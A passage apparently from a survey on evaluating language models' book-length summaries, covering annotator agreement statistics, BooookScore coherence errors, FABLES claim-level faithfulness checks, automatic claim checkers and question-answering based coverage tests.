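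The choice of pairs matters even more. The evaluation included models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and some summaries were nearly unreadable. If labelers agreed on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of close ones, they would agree on 80% of an equal mixture. Kappa would be 0.9 for the easy pairs and 0.3 for the close ones. Someone who wants to know whether a new model is slightly better than the last one needs the figure for close pairs.

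We can roughly estimate each reader's reliability with a simple model. Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that each reader independently identifies it with probability q. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 80% means that q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80, which makes q about 0.89. Each reader would be wrong about roughly one pair in nine.

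Other studies of literary text provide a rough comparison. In *LitSeg*, people compared answers to questions about such texts. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people, was 0.53 for five annotators on one set of questions and 0.65 for three on another. Agreement is often higher when the question is narrower. Two researchers who labeled false statements by type for *LongNovel* had kappas between 0.82 and 1.00. But a high kappa for spotting a wrong date doesn't mean the same people would agree about which summary is better overall.

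Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Suppose two people each call 95% of summaries coherent and give the same rating to 92% of all summaries. They would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so kappa is only 0.16. *MARCH* (2025) reports this effect for a question about answer quality to which nearly everyone said yes. Publishing the full table of ratings lets others see whether a low kappa comes from real disagreement or from a lack of bad summaries.

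### The same ranking with different scores

Two readers can rank summaries identically and still give them very different scores. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), people used a 1-to-10 scale to score a system's answers to 191 questions about whole books. Four sets of scores put the answers in a similar order, but the two most lenient annotators averaged 7.7 and a separate panel averaged 4.7. Fleiss' kappa was 0.07 because it counted any difference in score as a disagreement. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking the answers, but not for deciding whether a typical answer was good.

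Some studies use a much looser standard than exact matches and count ratings as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point. On a 7-point scale, two people who pick scores at random will match exactly 14% of the time (7/49) and come within one point 39% of the time (19/49). In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three people rated claims drawn from documents with text and tables. They gave identical ratings in 69% to 75% of cases and came within one point in 75% to 81%, depending on the criterion. The study also reports an ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a difference between 5 and 6 as smaller than one between 1 and 6.

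A many-facet Rasch model tries to separate strict raters from poor summaries. It estimates the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = summary quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for k

A rater who is one unit more severe than another has about 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this model to 1,600 news summaries rated by eight people and 17 language models.

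The method only works if the books share enough raters. If a book has only two raters and neither rates any other book, their low scores could mean that both are strict or that all the book's summaries are bad. Having raters judge several books makes it possible to tell which. Comparing models on the same book also avoids much of the problem.

### What two readers per book can establish

A second reader can reveal that a rating is uncertain. In the simple model above, two readers agree on 80% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 98% of the time. On the other 20%, one reader is right, but the ratings don't show which. With a third reader, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. To compare two models across many books, though, rating another 40 books may help more than adding a third reader for the same 40, since books differ in how hard they are to summarize.

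All of this assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. Wu and colleagues' labelers had the same training and followed the same guidelines, so they may have shared preferences that other readers lack. Shared preferences raise agreement without making judgments more accurate. If both labelers overvalue a smooth style, for example, they will agree on the wrong summary.

The raters had also just written their own summaries, and it is uncertain how this affected the comparison between people and models. A rater who dislikes other people's choices would mark down both the model's summary and the other labeler's. But the other labeler had learned the same rules for a good summary, so the human summary was more likely than the model's to match what the rater had in mind. Raters may also have recognized the models' summaries from their repetition and abrupt jumps.

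Experimenters could measure this bias by having a third person read the book and rate the summaries without writing one. If that person's ratings showed a smaller gap between human and model summaries, writing a summary first had probably affected the result. It is also unclear how many people rated the human summaries in Wu and colleagues' published examples. The procedure they describe would give each human summary only one rating, from the other labeler, but an average of 6.3 implies at least three.

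Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, question whether agreement should be the goal. They asked 20 volunteers to submit questions from their own work and choose among summaries of scientific abstracts. They did not measure agreement between volunteers, because a nurse and a computer scientist should want different things from a summary. Similarly, one reader of a novel may want the central romance and another the political plot around it. This argument applies to coverage and overall preference but much less to faithfulness, since who committed the murder in a mystery novel does not depend on what a reader wants. Telling raters the purpose of the summary would remove some of their disagreement about coverage.

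### Counting confusing sentences

*BooookScore* is a narrower test that measures only coherence. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books in two ways, once by merging and once by updating. They hired four experienced proofreaders to mark confusing passages and write a question about each. The proofreaders marked 1,193 points of confusion, 353 in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, which the researchers sorted into eight types.

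| Error type | What is wrong | Per 100 sentences, merged | Per 100 sentences, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Someone or something appears without enough explanation | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Discontinuity | The time or viewpoint changes suddenly | 1.6 | 2.2 |
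| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the summary conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Duplication | The summary repeats information | 1.2 | 2.1 |

One summary mentions "a mysterious man" who introduces the main character to a movement called Arrivalism, and an annotator asked who he was. In another passage, the main character appears to marry his brother to their mother.

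To automate the work, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions of the errors, two summaries with 42 annotated examples and the complete summary to be scored. GPT-4 then examined one sentence at a time and either reported no confusion or wrote a question and named the error type. The score for a summary is:

BooookScore = sentences with no reported confusion / all sentences

A 40-sentence summary with errors in four sentences scores 36/40, or 90%. A sentence with three errors counts the same as a sentence with one, and a missing motive counts as much as a grammatical slip.

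The researchers then asked the same four people to check marks on books they had not annotated. The checkers did not know whether a mark came from a person or GPT-4. They upheld 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. These percentages include partial agreement, where the checker found the passage confusing but thought the question was poor.

The 79.7% is precision, the share of marked problems that another person accepts, whereas Wu and colleagues' similar figure of 80% measures something else. The checkers saw each passage with a question that pointed out the supposed problem, which may have made them more likely to agree. Chang and colleagues could have measured how often people accept a baseless mark by mixing in randomly chosen passages with plausible questions.

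They did not measure recall, the share of all problems that annotators or GPT-4 find. If a summary has ten confusing sentences and GPT-4 correctly marks two and no others, precision is 100% but recall is only 20%, and the summary's score is too high. The average scores from human marks were close to GPT-4's (89.4 and 90.8 for merging, 82.1 and 82.4 for updating), but GPT-4 reported more omissions and fewer duplications than people did. Average scores can therefore be similar even when people and GPT-4 disagree about which sentences are confusing.

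A fluent false summary can get a perfect score because GPT-4 receives only the summary. Suppose a summary of a new mystery names the wrong murderer and gives her a clear motive and a full confession. If every sentence follows from the one before, GPT-4 may find no error to report. Leaving something out entirely can also help the score, because omission errors apply only to people and events the summary mentions. One of Claude 2's summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, left out the entire first generation. Claude 2's summaries made with the same passage size scored more than 90% on average.

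The score also differs from what people prefer overall. Merged summaries scored clearly higher but won the overall comparison by only 54 pairs to 44. If the pairs are a random sample, the true share of decided pairs that favor merging could be from about 45% to 65%. Some annotators accepted weaker coherence for more detail. Chang and colleagues call these preferences highly subjective, but only one person judged each pair, so they could not measure how much people would disagree about the same two summaries.

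### Reference summaries and model judges

Wu and colleagues also compared their models' summaries with BookSum's study-guide references. Their highest-scoring model on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, scored 43.2, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier model. But a program that used the reference to pick matching sentences from the book scored 46.6, even though sentences extracted this way do not make a good summary. For this test, they joined the summaries from one level below the root, because the root summary was much shorter than the references. They also could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen the books or guides in training. Chang and colleagues did not use ROUGE, because earlier work had found that its scores for GPT-3's summaries matched human judgments poorly.

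A model judge can instead give an overall rating without a reference. Subbiah and colleagues found that such ratings did not correlate well with those of the writers, who knew their own stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model judges correlate strongly with people when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when rating individual stories. Averaging over 100 stories reduces random errors to about a tenth of their size, but it does not reduce a consistent preference for one system's style. A model judge may therefore be adequate for choosing between two tree designs but unable to tell which books a tree summarized badly.

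It is hard to tell whether people agree with each other more than with a model when the two kinds of agreement are measured with different statistics. *Frankentext* (2025) had three people compare 20 pairs of long generated stories and reports that they always agreed with each other more than with the model. But it measures agreement among people with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement with the model with Pearson's correlation, which was 0.22 for development and about 0.41 for plot. The two statistics are on different scales, and alpha penalizes a constant difference in severity between raters, which Pearson's correlation ignores. A fairer comparison would calculate the same statistic for each pair of people and for each person paired with the model.

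Model judges are also sensitive to things that should not matter. Cachola and colleagues had a model lengthen and shorten summaries of scientific papers without changing their content, and most of the judges' scores moved steadily in one direction as the length changed. The rank correlation they report shows the direction of this effect but not its size. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, models that evaluated a novel in stages tended to keep their assessment of the early chapters even when later ones had serious problems. A judge that reads a book in stages could misjudge a summary of it in the same way.

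Running the judge several times may help only slightly. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared Llama 3.1's verdicts on summaries with human labels, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. One run averaged 59.1%, and a majority vote over three runs scored 61.4%.

Experimenters should also avoid letting a model judge its own summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) uses either the model that wrote the summaries or a second model as judge, whereas *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excludes each model's judgments of its own work. That exclusion removes only a model's direct bias toward its own summaries. Models with similar training may still rate the same style highly, and agreement among several judges would not reveal this shared bias. Experimenters can compare the models' judgments with people's on a sample of the books, but those people must have read the books.

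## Checking a summary claim by claim

An overall rating doesn't show which statements in a summary are false, and a coherence measure such as BooookScore cannot detect false statements. For FABLES, Kim and colleagues had readers judge summaries one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement from a summary, reworded so that someone can check it without seeing the rest.

### From a summary to a list of verdicts

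The procedure has four steps:

1. A model summarizes the book with a summary tree. Five models each worked on 26 books, which gave 130 summaries.
2. GPT-4 splits each summary into claims. Its instructions were to replace pronouns with names, include the time, place and cause where possible, and keep each claim to two sentences at most.
3. Someone who has read the book marks each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gives a reason and quotations.
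4. The same reader comments on the summary as a whole, including anything important that it leaves out.

One of the books was *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel about a war between two gods. The summary by Mixtral, an open-weight model, has a sentence in which a town prepares to fight "an unknown enemy - Dacre, the god of the Underlings". The wording is clumsy, but it names the enemy. GPT-4 split the sentence into two claims. The first is that the town is preparing for battle against an unknown enemy, and the second is only the words "Dacre, the god of the Underlings."

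A reader could reasonably mark the first claim as partly supported, explain that the attackers are Dacre's forces, and quote a passage that names him. The second claim has no verb, so the reader has to guess what to verify, and the summary may lose credit for a fact it contained. In the comment on the whole summary, the reader might add that the summary ends by listing the people the author thanks, which is not part of the story.

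Splits like this seem to be rare. Kim and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen claims back to their summaries and found nothing added or incorrect, though the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, or some 95 claims in the whole set. They also checked 20 summaries for missing claims and found that GPT-4 had skipped 3.8% of the sentences, mostly generic remarks about danger and intrigue.

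How finely the model splits a summary also affects the score. Suppose one of the three facts in a sentence is wrong. Treated as a single claim, the sentence is only partly supported and doesn't count as faithful, but split into three claims, it is two-thirds faithful. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both split their summaries the same way.

### What the readers found

Readers marked 77% of the set's 3,158 claims faithful, 13% partly supported, 8% unfaithful and 2% impossible to verify. The table gives the percentages for each model.

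| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (24 books) | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

The models date from early 2024 and were given passages of different lengths, so the differences in the table may reflect passage length as well as the model. For two books, Claude 3 Opus refused to merge the last two summaries because one of them described material such as a table of contents. Including those books lowers its share of faithful claims to 88.9%.

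Whether GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher depends on whether partly supported claims count as errors. GPT-4 has fewer unfaithful claims, but with partly supported claims included, its error rate is slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo's (20.5% against 19.7%).

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type, leaving out 42 that the readers had not explained clearly enough.

| What the claim is about | Share | Example | Reader's objection |
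|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father presses him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get him his dream job |
| Event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about a manuscript | She never confronts June |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly |
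| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story is non-linear | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Juniper feels admiration for Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

About half of the unfaithful claims (50.2%) needed indirect reasoning to refute, meaning the reader had to combine several pieces of evidence or argue that nothing in the book supports the claim. In one summary, two characters bond over shared experiences. The reader rejected this because one comes from a wealthy home and the other evidently does not. A single piece of evidence was enough for 36.8%, and the rest required a subjective judgment or information from outside the book. A claim could receive more than one label, but the percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of labels rather than of claims.

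Someone who doesn't know the book can rarely check a reader's verdict from the quotations alone. A quotation often contains "she" where the claim has a name, and a claim about a theme may rest on the entire novel.

Kim and colleagues could compare two readers for only two books. The readers agreed on 105 of 115 claims (91.3%), against about 77% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Those claims are less than 4% of the set. The check of readers' consistency with themselves found no contradictions, but it covered only 46 claims, so the true rate could still be about 6%.

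### What a list of true claims can hide

In *Divine Rivals*, the heroine exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who is really her rival Roman. GPT-4 Turbo's summary mentions Carver and Roman but not that they are the same person. A reader could mark the claims about each of them as faithful, and the score would not reflect this omission. One reader did object, in a comment on a summary of this novel, that it left out this "huge plot point".

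Claim checking covers only what a summary contains, so Kim and colleagues used the readers' comments to study omissions, emphasis and order. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries that received each complaint.

| Complaint | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something important is missing | 52.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 65.4 |
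| A key event is missing | 33.3 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 65.4 | 38.5 |
| Events are in the wrong order | 33.3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Minor matters get too much space | 20.8 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 46.2 |

Faithfulness and coverage don't always go together. Readers complained about omissions equally often for GPT-4 and Mixtral, although GPT-4's claims were faithful considerably more often. Claude 3 Opus did best on both, but readers still found something important missing from about half of its summaries, and at least a fifth of its summaries gave too much space to the end of the book.

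The readers wrote their comments without a checklist, so a summary that drew no complaint may still have omitted something important. The figures are also percentages of summaries, so a summary that omits one event counts the same as one that omits ten.

Measuring coverage more exactly requires a list of what a good summary should contain. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* uses a model to extract a tree of key facts from the book, then counts how many appear in a summary. An automatic filter decides which proposed facts to keep, and its decisions matched those of three postgraduate students about 96% of the time. Even if the facts are accurate, the score depends on whether the list includes what matters in the novel. If the model leaves an early clue off the list and the summary omits it too, the score does not drop.

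### Why 92% accuracy can mean little

The readers' verdicts on 3,158 claims cost $5,200, or about $1.65 each. Kim and colleagues tried to replace the readers with models that were given one claim and evidence from the book and judged whether the claim was true. They tested this on 723 claims from seven books, of which readers had marked 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful. They left out partly supported and unverifiable claims as too subjective. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book as input, reached an F1 score of 0.58 on the unfaithful claims.

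F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of the checker's accusations that are correct) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Claude 3 Opus correctly flagged 41 unfaithful claims, missed 28 and wrongly flagged 31 faithful ones. Its precision was therefore 41/72 (57%), its recall 41/69 (59%) and its F1 score 82/141 (0.58).

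Its accuracy, the share of all claims that it judged correctly, was 92%. A program that always answered "faithful" would do almost as well, because it would judge 654 of the 723 claims correctly, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful claims that a checker judges correctly, so the same program would score only 50%. The table compares the checker with the two models that read whole books.

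| Checker | Caught (of 69) | False alarms (of 654) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faithful" | 0 | 0 | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 28 | 48 | 87.7% | 66.6% | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 41 | 31 | 91.8% | 77.3% | 0.58 |

GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 false claims, but its accuracy is lower than that of a program that always answers "faithful". An F1 score calculated for the faithful claims would be just as misleading, because Claude 3 Opus scores 0.955 and that program scores 0.950.

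A checker that is often wrong about single claims could still be useful for ranking summarizers if its mistakes balanced out for each summarizer. Claude 3 Opus's mistakes nearly balanced out over all 723 claims, but not for individual summarizers. It marked 72 claims as unfaithful in total, and readers marked 69. In this test, readers marked 6.7% of GPT-4's claims and 13.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's as unfaithful, while Claude 3 Opus marked 11.7% and 10.5%, which puts the two models in the wrong order.

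The checking was also expensive, because the model had to process the entire book again for each claim. The run with Claude 3 Opus cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim, which is almost as much as the readers cost. It cost less to give GPT-4 Turbo five short passages found by keyword search, but its F1 fell to 0.25. It scored only 0.26 with the readers' quotations as evidence, probably because the quotations lack context. Three-quarters of the 28 false claims that Claude 3 Opus missed required indirect reasoning to check.

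### Checkers since 2024

Training a small model to check claims can make checking cheaper. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) does this with 19,000 claims that models wrote about 479 public-domain books. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of true and false claims from an entire book, only 27% of the claims in a sample were free of faults. Many were duplicates or came with explanations that cited the wrong chapters. *CLIPPER* therefore has models first compress each book into chapter outlines and a short summary, then write the claims from those. This raised the share without faults to 83%, at about five cents per claim.

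Training on these claims raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha's human-written claims. Both tests score claims in pairs, so random guessing gives 25%. Pham and colleagues suggest that people write about details that the outlines leave out. Claims from summaries may lack such details too, so the trained models could do better on them than on NoCha. But the false claims in the training data are deliberate alterations of true ones, and a summarizer's mistakes may be different.

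False claims remained harder than true ones. A trained version of Qwen2.5 7B wrongly accepted 97 false claims and wrongly rejected 37 true ones. A larger model did better on NoCha, where OpenAI's o1-preview led with a score of 67.4% when Pham and colleagues wrote their paper.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the summary tree itself to check claims. For each claim in the final summary, a model picks out sentences from the summaries one level down that support or contradict it, then gives a verdict. If the model finds support, it next checks the sources of the summaries it picked sentences from. If it doesn't, it checks the sources of every summary it has just examined, in case it overlooked something. It continues down to the book, but stops early after a set number of consecutive negative verdicts.

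The test of the method used 734 claims about 22 of the FABLES books. Some of the intermediate summaries from FABLES had not been kept, so new summary trees were generated. The next table shows how well several checkers found claims that the book does not fully support. The F1 scores were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing through the tree, stopping after three negative verdicts | 75.6% | 70.8% | 0.73 |
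| Tracing through the tree, stopping after one | 44.1% | 86.5% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 39.6% | 69.8% | 0.51 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to check claims | 29.9% | 60.4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 33.7% | 31.2% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 68.0% | 17.7% | 0.28 |

The 0.73 is not directly comparable with Claude 3 Opus's 0.58, because the summaries were new and "not fully supported" is a broader category than "unfaithful". The fairest comparison in the table is between tracing and retrieval, since both used GPT-4o with the same instructions for reaching a verdict, and tracing was clearly better. The low scores for whole-book reading may be partly due to the models used, because Metropolitansky and Larson didn't test GPT-4o that way.

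The result suggests that decomposition can help check a summary as well as write one. The right stopping rule depends on the purpose. Stopping after one negative verdict catches more errors, but more than half of the claims it flags are correct, so a person would have to review them.

In August 2026, *LongNovel* still found that models could not reliably detect false statements in summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. But it tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The other two studies also used models that are now old or small, so the three together provide little evidence about how well the best models of 2026 would do.

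### Errors that readers miss

All of these scores treat human verdicts as correct. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on summaries of short stories from Reddit, most of them under a page long. Three people hired through Upwork judged every sentence of 96 summaries, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them objected to the same sentence. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, and 63.5% of the summaries passed.

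Three of the researchers then judged the summaries themselves and discussed every disagreement. They found errors in 19 summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed errors in 11 that the annotators had caught. In a third method, GPT-4 generated a list of possible errors and new annotators decided whether each was real. This method raised the most objections, but its suggestions sometimes persuaded annotators to accept an error that wasn't there, so the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

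With the three sets of labels merged, only 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful. The original annotators had identified 35 of the 60 unfaithful ones. Many of the missed errors are small. In one story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but in the summary one man does both. Merging can overstate the number of errors, because a summary counts as unfaithful if either the annotators or the researchers objected to it, even if the other group would have disagreed.

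The choice of labels changed how well an automatic checker seemed to perform compared with the researchers. Subbiah and colleagues split the summaries into claims, as in FABLES, and had GPT-4 check each one. Against the annotators' labels, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 67% and the researchers' was 69%, which would have made GPT-4 look as good as an expert. Against the merged labels, GPT-4 scored 65% and the researchers 86%, though this comparison favors the researchers because the merged labels include their own verdicts.

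Readers of novels may miss even more, because they have to remember a much longer text. But Kim and colleagues also asked for evidence supporting faithful claims, which should discourage readers from approving a claim without thinking. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Most of the books had only one reader, so some of the 654 claims labeled "faithful" in the test of automatic checkers are probably false.

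This means the F1 of 0.58 could be too low or too high. If 10 of Claude 3 Opus's 31 false alarms were real errors that the reader had missed, its F1 would rise to 0.68. If the reader and Claude had also both missed another 20 errors, the F1 would fall back to 0.60. To find out how many false alarms were real errors, a second reader could judge only the claims on which the first reader and Claude disagree. To estimate how many errors both miss, experimenters could mix in claims they have deliberately made false and count how many of these both miss, although deliberate errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

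## Scoring a summary by answering questions from it

Checking a summary's claims can show whether they are true, but not what the summary leaves out. In an extrinsic test, experimenters write questions about the book, give a question-answering model only the summary, and treat its score as a measure of what the summary kept. They can reuse the questions to score any number of summaries without rereading the book.

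Hirao, Sasaki and Isozaki evaluated summaries through question answering as early as 2001. Scialom and colleagues (2019) developed SummaQA, an automatic measure of whether questions about a source can be answered from its summary. QAGS, developed by Alex Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), takes questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source, so it measures faithfulness instead of coverage.

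### The 2021 experiment

Wu and colleagues ran this test on NarrativeQA. They gave the answering model, UnifiedQA, either the final summary of a story or the depth-1 summaries joined together, which are the root's input. The summarizing models had not been trained to answer questions.

| What the answers were based on | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary, 175B model | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| Depth-1 summaries, 175B model | 21.0 | 10.5 |
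| Depth-1 summaries, 175B model trained on first subtrees only | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Depth-1 summaries, 6B model | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Passages from the story, found separately for each question | 32.0 | 11.1 |

The last row shows a retrieval system by Izacard and Grave (2020), the best of its time, which had about a hundredth as many parameters. It leads by more than 10 points on ROUGE-L but by only about half a point on METEOR. METEOR accepts synonyms, so part of the ROUGE-L gap may come from differences in wording. In later tests by Bonomo and colleagues, neither measure agreed well with human judgments, so it is hard to tell how far behind the summaries were.

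The depth-1 summaries probably did better than the final one because they are longer. Any sentence that the root drops may contain an answer. A reader might still prefer the final summary, since the depth-1 summaries are separate texts placed end to end. Length may also partly explain why the model trained on first subtrees did slightly better than the one trained on full trees. On the BookSum books, its depth-1 summaries averaged 806 tokens, compared with 719 for the full-tree model.

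Tests of this kind have to control for length. Summaries of scientific papers from Wang and colleagues' quiz-based system averaged 2,084 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 982. Human judges noticed the difference, so the researchers added a version of their system's summaries that GPT-4o had shortened to about 1,573 words. *BookAsSumQA* limits every summary to 300 tokens.

### A floor and a ceiling

A ROUGE-L score of 21 is hard to interpret on its own, so Wu and colleagues also ran the answering model, UnifiedQA, with empty summaries as a floor and with the Wikipedia summaries as a ceiling.

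A model can earn much of its NarrativeQA score without reading the story. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, a model called BART scored 16.8 on ROUGE-L without any story text, more than two-thirds of the 24.5 it scored with passages found by keyword search. BART was trained on NarrativeQA questions, so it may have learned what typical answers look like. UnifiedQA might score differently without text, but its 18.5 with the final summaries is less impressive beside BART's 16.8.

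Experimenters can report where a summary falls between the two controls:

share of the range = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With an invented floor of 12 and ceiling of 48, a score of 21 is 9/36, or 25% of the range.

The controls also have to use the same answering model as the test, because a better model would raise the score even if the summary stayed the same. Larger versions of UnifiedQA scored higher with every kind of summary except the empty one, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the answering model was a main bottleneck.

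Giving the model an empty summary also doesn't fully test its prior knowledge, because a question without a title may not reveal which book it is about. In their closed-book runs, Du and colleagues gave the model the novel's name along with the question. This is a stricter baseline for any summary that names enough characters for a model to recognize the book.

A more serious problem is that the ceiling is circular. Kočiský and colleagues had people write the questions from those same Wikipedia summaries, so the summaries contain nearly all the answers. An equally good summary that covered different events would lose points for each difference, so the gap between a tree's score and this ceiling reflects both real omissions and reasonable differences in selection.

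A fairer ceiling would be the score of a summary of the same length by someone who had read the book but had not seen the questions or the Wikipedia article. Wu and colleagues had such summaries for their 40 books from 2020, but NarrativeQA dates from 2017 and has no questions about those books.

### Summarizing before the question is known

In these tests, the tree was finished before any question was asked. Wu and colleagues compared the results with those of their question-specific trees, in which the model sees the question at every node. They judged a sample of the final outputs themselves and found correct answers to 29 of 100 questions with the question-specific trees and 10 of 100 with general summaries. The totals rise to 37 and 22 if they include answers that were partly correct or could be inferred.

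People judged these outputs directly, so UnifiedQA's mistakes did not affect the comparison. But the judges had also devised the method, and the sample was small. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% range for the 19-point difference is roughly 8 to 30 points.

If both counts refer to the same 100 questions, the model could find the answers to at least 19 of them and carry them to the root, but did so only when it was given the question. The final summary has at most 384 tokens for a story of about 60,000, or one token for more than 150 tokens of story. Without a question, the model has to predict at every node what someone will later want to know.

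A low score for a general summary is therefore weak evidence against decomposition. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* also points out that a summary generally can't answer every question about a book. The 71 questions that were not fully answered even when every node was given the question are more worrying. The tree may not have caused some of those failures, because NarrativeQA pairs some questions with the wrong book.

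A compromise is to build one general tree and use it only to decide where to look. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) have a model divide each chapter into scenes and organize them under storylines. For each question, a search program supplies up to 20 scenes. The model then either answers or picks a storyline, whose title becomes the next search, for up to 10 rounds. Because the scenes are original text, the model can use details that the tree omits, so a correct answer is not evidence that the tree's summaries contained the information needed to answer.

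### Four causes of a wrong answer

A wrong answer can have four causes: the fact is missing from the summary, the summary has it wrong, the answering model failed, or the question is faulty. In an invented example, a model reads this summary of a novel:

*Edith returns to her family's lighthouse after her father drowns. Letters reveal that he was hiding a smuggler called Crane. Her brother Tom burns the letters. Edith reports Crane to the police, Tom emigrates to Canada, and Edith stays to run the lighthouse.*

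In the novel, Tom's wife burns the letters. The rest of the summary is correct.

| | Question | Answer key | Model's answer | Mark | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where does Edith return to? | The lighthouse | The lighthouse | Right | |
| 2 | How did her father die? | He drowned | He drowned | Right | |
| 3 | Whom was he hiding? | Crane | Crane | Right | |
| 4 | Who burns the letters? | Tom's wife | Tom | Wrong | False in the summary |
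| 5 | Why does Edith report Crane? | He let her father drown | Unknown | Wrong | Missing from the summary |
| 6 | Who runs the lighthouse at the end? | Edith | Tom | Wrong | Answering model failed |
| 7 | What does Edith find in the boat? | Her father's watch | Unknown | Wrong | Missing from the summary |
| 8 | Where does Tom emigrate to? | Australia | Canada | Wrong | Faulty question (wrong key) |
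| 9 | What is Crane's trade? | Smuggling | Smuggling | Right | |
| 10 | In which season does Edith return? | Winter | Winter | Right | |

The model answers five of the ten questions correctly, but the summary contains the true answers to six (1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9). The model got question 10 right by guessing. Only questions 4, 5 and 7 show faults in the summary. The omission in question 5 is serious because it leaves Edith's main decision unexplained, but the watch in question 7 may be a detail that any good summary would omit.

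To find the cause, someone should first check the answer key against the book, or question 8 will look like an error in the summary. They should then look for the true answer in the summary. If it is there, the answering model made the error; otherwise, the summary either omits the fact or states it incorrectly.

Part of this can be automated by giving the answering model the passage of the book that contains the answer. If the model still answers incorrectly, the problem is probably with the model or the question. This check requires a record of where each answer occurs, which NarrativeQA doesn't have.

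A summary sometimes implies an answer without stating it. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the answering model named England as the country although the summary mentioned only London. Experimenters need to decide beforehand whether such answers count as present.

### Agreement with human ratings

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, compared question-based scores with human ratings on seven sets of summaries, none of them of novels. To measure coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document and then tries to answer them from the summary alone:

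coverage = questions that receive an answer / all questions

Any answer counts, right or wrong. In the lighthouse example, the summary would score 7 out of 10 because it answers question 4, though incorrectly.

The table shows how closely these coverage scores matched human ratings, measured by Kendall's τ. QuestEval is an earlier measure that uses questions about both the document and the summary.

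| Method | Scientific papers | Government reports | Reddit posts | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongSumEval*, 32B model | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| *LongSumEval*, 8B model | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| QuestEval | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

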